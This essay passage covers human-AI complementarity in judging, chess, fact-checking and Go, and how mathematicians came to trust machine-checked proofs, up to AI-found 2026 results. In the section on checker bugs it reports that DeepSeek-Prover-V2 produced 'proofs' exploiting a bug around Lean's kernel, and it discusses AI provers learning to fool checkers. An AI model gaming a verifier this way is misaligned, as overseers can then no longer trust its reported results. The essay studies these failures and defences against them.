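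*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, a few of whom outperformed the algorithm. Their overrides may have been useful because they knew something relevant that the algorithm didn't. Giving a statistical model additional information about the cases improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. This fits that explanation, but with so few judges it is only suggestive.

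### What happens when people hold the final say

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, where *g* is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. They did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23.

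Outperforming people who work alone is a low standard for people with AI advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose AI adviser is more accurate than she is can meet it by always taking the advice.

Results varied greatly with who was better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%.

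In the bird result, the machine was the weaker judge, and it improved the stronger human judges by a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. But people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was better, the weaker judge was usually in charge. With ideal weights, a team can't do worse than its better member, because it can ignore the other one. The losses must therefore come from how people and AI combined their judgements. It is harder to tell whether training people to defer or giving them less say would prevent them, because so few of the experiments tried anything but human control.

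Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As of October 2026, it had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better party. The shortfall is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory but plausible, because when the work is divided, nobody has to decide whom to believe on every question.

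### How different human and machine mistakes are

People and machines can complement each other only if they make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this by having 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort 4,800 distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects into 16 categories. They then estimated how closely different judges' leanings matched after accounting for the correct answer. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs.

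A statistical model then merged the answers of each pair. A person and a program could do better than two programs even when each program was more accurate than the person, but only if the difference in accuracy fell within what Steyvers and colleagues call a "relatively narrow band." In their theory, the band is wider but still limited when human and machine errors are completely independent. This is a stricter requirement than for the weighted average, which an independent judge always improves at least slightly, because here the person has to help more than a second program would.

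Confidence ratings also helped. For the most distorted pictures, merging only the chosen labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both sides' confidence and a correction for each side's typical errors raised it to 74.8%. The model had learned from pictures with known answers how the two kinds of judge behaved, so no person had to decide when to defer. This gave it the kind of joint record that Peng and colleagues say such teams need.

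### Choosing whom to trust

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used a chess experiment without human players to isolate the choice between two advisers. One adviser, Maia, had learned from human games and played like a strong amateur. The other, Leela, had learned entirely by playing itself. When they recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, and its score was the share of available points it won.

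| Who chose the moves, with advisers of similar strength | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A manager trained only to tell which adviser to trust | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 if it had been free to choose its own moves, but as a manager it gained little from searching more deeply. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although weaker players had to continue from there. The trained manager did better without seeing the recommended moves. It used only the position and had learned from game results which adviser tended to do better there.

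They then replaced Leela with progressively stronger versions. At the first step up, both managers could still make the team better than Leela alone, and the strong engine was now the better manager. When the gap between Leela and Maia grew further, neither manager could improve on Leela. The oracle still produced large gains, apparently because Maia had a few very valuable moves that were hard to distinguish from its many mistakes.

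The oracle's score overstates how much Maia could contribute, because the oracle had advance information about the opponent's replies. With that information, any player would benefit from a choice of two moves, whoever suggested them. But the failure of the other managers fits the table of weights well. As the stronger partner improves, the weaker one's useful contributions become rarer, and finding them takes more skill.

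*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used the AI's confidence to decide when to ask people. People and an AI with access to web search checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

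| Who rated the sentences | All 1,918 | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall, but they decided only about 15% of the cases, and they were better than the AI on those, as the override condition requires. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it worked about as well as any on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. People and the AI together also beat the AI alone at a range of other cutoffs.

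When raters could see the web evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer helped, and seeing everything the AI had produced made them less accurate. Dividing the sentences between the AI and unaided people was still more accurate than using either alone.

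Jain and a new group of researchers then tried to extend this to judgements closer to AI safety, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, choosing tasks that AI found difficult. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the groups were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always chose correctly between the two would have scored 78%.

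That gap probably overstates what people knew that the AI didn't. On a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would also be right in half of the cases the AI gets wrong. Shi and colleagues also found no reliable way to exploit the gap. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

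AI assistance seemed to make people less useful as a check. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong. With a list of possible answers from that model, they were right on only 20.6%. They did better with the list on questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. In the weighted average, the help raised *r*. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that measuring only an assisted reviewer's overall accuracy could hide a decline in her ability to catch the model's errors.

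### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

The board game Go shows how independent a very strong machine's mistakes can be from people's. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo misjudged until it was too late. A human expert learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

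A machine found this weakness after a great deal of training, so its discovery isn't evidence that people would have noticed it unprompted. But amateurs easily learn to recognise the danger. A much weaker player helping KataGo could probably have overruled it correctly in these positions, but would have had almost nothing to add elsewhere. Such positions seem to be rare in ordinary games, so the gain in average strength would have been tiny. Against an opponent who steers towards them, though, the weaker player's help could have decided nearly every game.

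Making the machine robust by itself has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, using 8% of the computing power that went into the defence, the attacker won 92% of its games. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new variant of the ring attack won 90% of its games against it, and 42% when the defender searched far more deeply. The third defence, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, didn't remove the weakness either.

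The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defending program had more time to search. But most successful attacks were versions of the same trick, which people could still easily see through. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it rarely loses because of them.

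## How mathematicians came to trust proofs no person can read through

In chess and Go, the result of the game eventually shows whether the machine was right. Mathematics has no such test, and for most of its history the only way to find out whether a proof was correct was to have other mathematicians read it. That stopped being enough in 1976, when a computer carried out part of a proof that was too long for anyone to check by hand.

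### The four-colour theorem

The proof was of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

Kempe's strategy remained usable despite his mistake. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest of them. Every map contains at least one of a short list of local arrangements, such as a region with exactly three neighbours. Removing that arrangement leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for what remains. If the arrangement can always be put back without a fifth colour, perhaps after swapping some colours, it is called "reducible", and the smallest map that needs a fifth colour can't contain it. The theorem is therefore proved by finding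 a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. Kempe's mistake was in the colour swaps he used for a region with five neighbours, which don't always work.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a list that worked, but it was much longer. They cut it to 1,936 arrangements and then to 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), and used computers at the University of Illinois to show that each was reducible. A proof of reducibility must account for every way of colouring the ring of regions around the arrangement. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only by renaming the colours are counted as one.

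Many mathematicians objected that they had no way to know whether the computer had done this correctly. A power surge, for example, might have made it skip the one arrangement that would have invalidated the proof. Mathematicians gradually came to accept the proof. In 1997 another team published a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, which was accepted immediately, according to Quanta Magazine. A third proof, from March 2026, uses 8,202 arrangements and yields a faster way to colour maps. Nobody has yet found a proof that doesn't need a computer.

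### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the best-known case against the 1976 proof three years later. He argued that a proof must be convincing, expressible in formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that a human mathematician can go through it and verify it. The four-colour proof was convincing, but no one could survey it. Readers had to trust the computer's result for a crucial step, much as they might trust the result of an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem as proved meant changing the meaning of "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017) connect the dispute to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and argue that some of the supposed problems disappear when viewed in those terms.

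A proof's surveyability does not guarantee that readers will catch its errors. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone to read, yet its error went unnoticed for 11 years. A careful computation could well be more reliable than many careful readers.

But people also read proofs to find out why a theorem is true, and a long list of checked cases does little to explain that. Even Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". The computer's work therefore drew two complaints, one about certainty and one about understanding, and mathematicians have made much more progress on certainty.

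### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They supposed that a denser packing existed and narrowed down what it could look like, until they had to consider only one ball and its near neighbours. The pattern of neighbours forms a graph, a network of points and lines. One program listed every graph that a counterexample could have, and others showed that no arrangement of balls fits any of them.

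Twelve referees worked on the proof for years, until they were exhausted and quit, Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They found the steps they examined closely essentially correct and strongly believed that the approach worked, but they couldn't vouch for the whole proof. The full proof was published in 2006 without their complete certification, according to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*.

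By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to bypass the referees, which he announced in January 2003. It would rewrite the whole proof, programs included, in a form that let a computer check every step against the rules of logic. An international team finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code.

| Part of the proof | Size | Time for the formal check |
|---|---|---|
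| Written argument | About 300 pages | About 5 hours |
| List of possible graphs | 18,762 graphs | A few hours |
| Systems of linear inequalities | 43,078 systems | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | More than 23,000 | About 5,000 processor-hours |

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant one they found was in the hardest estimate of the original text, and they repaired it. They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs, though the original proof happened not to trigger it. The referees had been right to believe the result, but these errors justified their decision not to certify the proof.

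Hales and colleagues note that they redesigned the argument to make it easier to formalize, so Flyspeck confirms the theorem but doesn't show that the 1998 proof was free of error.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Flyspeck relied on proof assistants, programs such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light in which people write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians call the writing formalization. It goes roughly like this:

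1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in the assistant's language.
2. Someone, or something, supplies a proof.
3. The assistant fills in what the author left implicit and breaks the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small core program, the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. One bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

HOL Light, which checked most of Flyspeck, has a kernel of a few hundred lines, with ten basic inference rules and three axioms. Lean also passes explicit proofs to a small trusted kernel, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

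Nobody has to trust whoever found the proof, because finding it and checking it are separate jobs. The linear inequalities in Flyspeck show how this works. Suppose one wants to prove that no numbers *x* and *y* satisfy all of these:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the *y* terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But the third inequality gives 2.42x ≥ 12.1, so the three can't all hold. Finding the multipliers is the hard part, and Flyspeck used ordinary, unverified software for that. If the software produces bad multipliers, the arithmetic yields no contradiction and the check fails, so a bug there can waste time but can't make a false theorem pass.

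The same holds for human contributors. Hales writes that any formal proof of a lemma helps the project, no matter who produced it or how. In 2023 Terence Tao led a project to formalize a result he had just proved with three colleagues. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how he divided the proof into lemmas of about five lines and let volunteers claim them online. Tao didn't need to check their proofs or even know how good the volunteers were at mathematics. The kernel checks proofs from AI systems, which are increasingly the contributors, in the same way, but there is no such checker for claims about whether an AI system is safe.

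### When the checker is wrong

All the trust now depends on the kernel, and kernels sometimes have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.) Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports.

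The proof got through because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on a complicated kind of data type. nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere, and the proof exploited both gaps. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, so the trick only worked with an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Lean's release note (2026) of 28 July announced the kernel repair and promised more investment in independent checkers.

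The episode is a good argument for small kernels. HOL Light constructs such data types outside its kernel, so a mistake there can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles them itself, so it has more code that must be correct.

It also shows how a second checker can help. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that these bugs tend to survive testing because the developer "did not even consider the error condition", which someone writing a new checker from scratch might consider. But as with human and machine forecasts, the second checker helps only if its errors differ from the first's. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers, lists ones written in Rust, Haskell, C# and other languages. One of them, from the *Lean4Lean* project, closely follows the official kernel's code, so the site's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that this checker probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and isn't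 really independent.

No one is likely to hit two such bugs by accident, but a prover trained to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three "proofs" by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that exploited a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. Lean reported no error, even though the theorems never reached the kernel. Hales and colleagues quote advice that an auditor should assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent error is improbable. This seems right for AI provers, whether or not they can be called malicious. One doesn't need to trust the finder of a proof, but the checking then has to withstand a finder that gains from fooling it.

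### What the kernel does not check

Even a perfect proof-checking kernel verifies only that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it was given. People still have to check several other things.

- **The statement.** *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. Leave out the condition that the set isn't empty, and the theorem is false. Reverse the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", and it becomes trivial, since every value is at least as large as itself.
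- **The definitions.** *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, reports a faulty definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It covered the coefficients beyond the polynomial's highest power too. Those are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial qualified.
- **The axioms.** Anyone can declare a claim to be an axiom, and the kernel will then let proofs use it. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so this is easy to check. *Formal Conjectures* allows only Lean's three standard ones.

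A statement can also mean something unexpected because of the assistant's own conventions. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance price : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - price :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The first two lines state that for any balance and any price, the balance minus the price is at least zero. The last line proves this by citing the fact that every natural number is at least zero. The proof doesn't show that a purchase can never overdraw an account, although it appears to. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. A price of 5 would overdraw a balance of 3 by 2, but Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0. The statement would be false if ℕ were replaced with ℤ, the integers. If ℕ were kept and the price were required to be no more than the balance, the statement would be true for the reason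 a reader would expect.

Division can mislead in a similar way. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so one can prove that 1/x = 0 has a solution, x = 0.

These conventions exist for convenience. In a discussion in the Lean prover community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example. It holds in Lean even when *c* is zero, because both sides are then zero, so users don't have to keep proving that *c* is nonzero. One alternative is to add "undefined" as a third truth value, but Paulson (2021) points out in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* that this would mean giving up classical logic.

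The subtraction rule has spoiled real problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems for testing AI provers. It concerns two sets of numbers, where *a* and *b* run over the positive whole numbers:

M = all numbers a² + 1, N = all numbers b² − 4b + 5

On paper, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so N contains all of M plus the number 1. The Lean version states this using natural numbers, which can't be negative. For *b* = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b should be negative, but Lean evaluates it as zero. N therefore shrinks to {5, 10, 17, …}, and M becomes the larger set. This makes the formal statement false, so a prover loses a mark for failing to prove something that can't be proved.

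Other mistakes make a problem too easy. An olympiad problem in another test set concerned an endless repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number below N, including zero, be a period. But zero always counts as a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

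A kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem a mathematician intended, and sometimes people discover a mismatch only because the proof is suspiciously easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say this happened with a problem of Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue, which the AI system Aristotle solved in a weaker form than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports instead that the formal statement had an unintended extra condition, which Aristotle's proof didn't use. Both accounts could be true if the wording had more than one flaw.

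### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalization can also help with the other complaint about computer proofs, that they don't improve anyone's understanding. In his December 2020 challenge, *Liquid tensor experiment*, the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked users of proof assistants to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem matters for their project of rebuilding parts of analysis on more algebraic foundations. The proof was so intricate that Scholze still had small doubts about it, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details.

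Johan Commelin and a team using Lean announced a proof of the central technical step on 28 May 2021 and completed the whole project on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean prover community's *lean liquid*. The project confirmed that the theorem was correct. During the work, Commelin also found that a simpler, explicit construction could replace some of the advanced tools used in the argument.

Scholze also learned why the argument worked, which he said in June 2021 he hadn't understood when he issued the challenge. The team had to formalize some convex geometry for one of the lemmas, and this made him realize that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers. Hales had a similar experience with Flyspeck. Almost every week until near the end, he judged that improving the mathematics would advance the project more than formalizing what he already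 had.

So Tymoczko's worry was partly misplaced. People can still come to understand a proof that a machine checks, and preparing it for the machine may even help them. But in both projects people did the preparing. If an AI system writes the formal proof as well, mathematicians will be certain that the proof is correct, but it is much less clear that they will gain insight from it.

### What is left to read

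After all the work on Flyspeck, someone who wants to know whether the Kepler conjecture is true can skip the half a million lines and read one formal statement. In ordinary notation, it is:

For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V.

The points of V are the centres of balls of radius 1. The statement doesn't mention density, so it takes some mathematics to see that it is Kepler's conjecture. Each ball has 1/r³ of the volume of a sphere of radius r, so apart from effects at the boundary, the density is the number of centres divided by r³. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and the second term approaches zero as r grows. Hales and colleagues also prove a list of basic facts about their versions of π, square roots and distance, as evidence that these are the usual ones.

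The team considers the greatest remaining risk to be a step that was done by hand. They classified the graphs in Isabelle and did the rest of the proof, including formal checks of thousands of inequalities, in HOL Light, so someone had to translate the statement of the classification result from one system to the other.

The amount left to read isn't always so small. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives the example of a library in which "IsPrime" means a prime greater than 3. A proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6 would be correct, but a reader who trusted the name would not notice that 2 and 3 are exceptions. To be safe, she would have to read every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, and reread them whenever the library changed. As people rely on more formal results, this soon becomes too much to read.

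Even experts miss errors in short statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition to the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Its maintainers have still had to fix 291 faulty statements, and an audit of 100 found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Half of those had only minor shifts in meaning, but four were impossible to prove as written and three were weaker than intended. The maintainers now also have AI provers try to prove and disprove the statements, mainly because a successful proof or disproof tends to expose mistakes in the wording.

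Formalization has reduced what a person must check from hundreds of pages to, at best, a few lines and the definitions behind them, but an expert still has to check those lines. Tao wrote little of the code for his 2023 project, which he took as a sign that mathematicians could lead such work without being skilled Lean programmers. He added that they would need to know enough to state the lemmas, even if they couldn't prove them.

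## What mathematicians still do when machines find the proofs

Tao planned his next large project, the Equational Theories Project, around machines from the start. He launched it in September 2024 to study operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, and the laws they may obey, such as x + y = y + x. For every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, participants tried to determine whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That made 4,694 × 4,693 questions, or just over 22 million. Automated provers settled most of them in bulk, volunteers worked on the ones the provers couldn't settle, and Lean checked the answers. In *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), the participants report that they settled every question.

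In that arrangement, people worked on the hard cases. By the autumn of 2026, machines were solving those as well. What people did afterwards depended mostly on how much of the argument they could follow. The four results below, all from 2026, are ordered from easiest to hardest to follow.

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who found the proof | Who checked it | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
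| Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | The AI model Fable | Anyone with algebra software | Terence Tao |
| Unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Paul Erdős, 1946 | An internal OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians | The same nine |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses are false (October) | Computer scientists, who had assumed they were true | An internal Anthropic model | Two computer scientists | The same two |
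| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Claude | Proof checkers, plus people who read the statement | Nobody yet, in full |

### Results that people could follow

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to one whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. To refute this, one writes down a few polynomials, multiplies out the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant, and substitutes two different points to show that the map sends both to the same place, so no other map can undo it.

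Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that Fable's counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A reader can therefore confirm the counterexample within minutes but still needs an explanation of where the polynomials came from.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured an upper limit, and most mathematicians believed him, but OpenAI's model found a construction that exceeds it using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance and presented a streamlined version. One of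 them, Jacob Tsimerman, called the construction "definitely intimidating". Another, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

People substantially improved the model's result within weeks. Four mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can both grow. Of the four results, this is the clearest case of people getting new mathematics from reading a machine's proof.

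For the October result, people changed the theorem itself. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. They had similarly assumed that the exponent couldn't go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An Anthropic model proved both assumptions wrong. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof, and their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), brings the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

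For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent would save about 1% of the steps, even with no extra overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made the theorem stronger, but the model had already done what nobody else had managed.

### What Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of the zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

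On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is likely more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

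The main evidence of who did what is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them working on combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and that he found the real situation corresponding to it. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example is a decision about theta lifts, which carry functions from one system of symmetries to another. The proof chains many of them together, and for a sum over primes of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expects that line alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the finished result on 16 November.

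It's hard to tell from this how much Alpöge himself contributed. He is describing his own work, and he is employed by the company whose model he praises, though these two facts might bias him in opposite directions. Nobody has published a run in which Claude started from the same literature without him. The closest comparison is an earlier attempt, reported by Anthropic, in which somebody asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The later attempt may have done better because Alpöge directed it, or because it benefited from a better model and from OpenAI's announcement.

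### What people had to read

A week before the release, a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within about a day.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
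2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem in the archive.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first question takes any number theory. In ordinary notation, the statement that Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* comes to this:

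For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, as it does with division by zero, so the statement excludes 1. It helps a lot that this wording was already in the library, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a statement that was easier to prove.

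The archive also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and the release supplied its own wording for that hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause. Two of them are true only because they use < rather than ≤. With ≤, they would include actual zeros whose real part is 0 and would be false, so a reader has to understand why the inequality is strict. The reader has twenty-odd lines to read, plus the definitions behind them, for 17 million lines of proof.

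The checking itself was quick. According to Sutherland's page, one independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64. Unusually, con-leche has itself been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Its developer, Breitner (2026), explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. He considers the risk of AI provers exploiting such bugs theoretical so far, but verified checkers would protect against it.

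Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude thus helped find the proof and operate the programs that checked it. Checks that all ran through one assistant would not be independent, but this matters little here because the tools and files are public and many people got the same output.

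### How far anyone understands it

Rubinstein has also tried to explain the proof. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), links to a guide he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide had 164 pages the day after the release and 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language, proves none of them outright, and lists what it takes from the Lean code. A reader who worked through all 265 pages would know how the proof ends and what the middle must establish, but would still depend on Lean for the middle.

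On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted two rewritten proofs of the same theorems, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. The compact version is over 200 times shorter than the original, and six checkers accepted it in Rubinstein's test. So the original length was a poor guide to how hard the mathematics is. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke, and puts the real length at 60,000 pages. He added that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

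The machine's proof is still 76,000 lines of Lean after compression, and it doesn't explain the result. Four days after the release, Williams wrote that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians are also reading a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. He says it is far from ready, but if it holds up, people may understand a human proof of the hypothesis before they understand the machine's.

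### When the statement is too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis was a lucky case because its statement is short and was already in the library. The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, knowing what the formal theorem means requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

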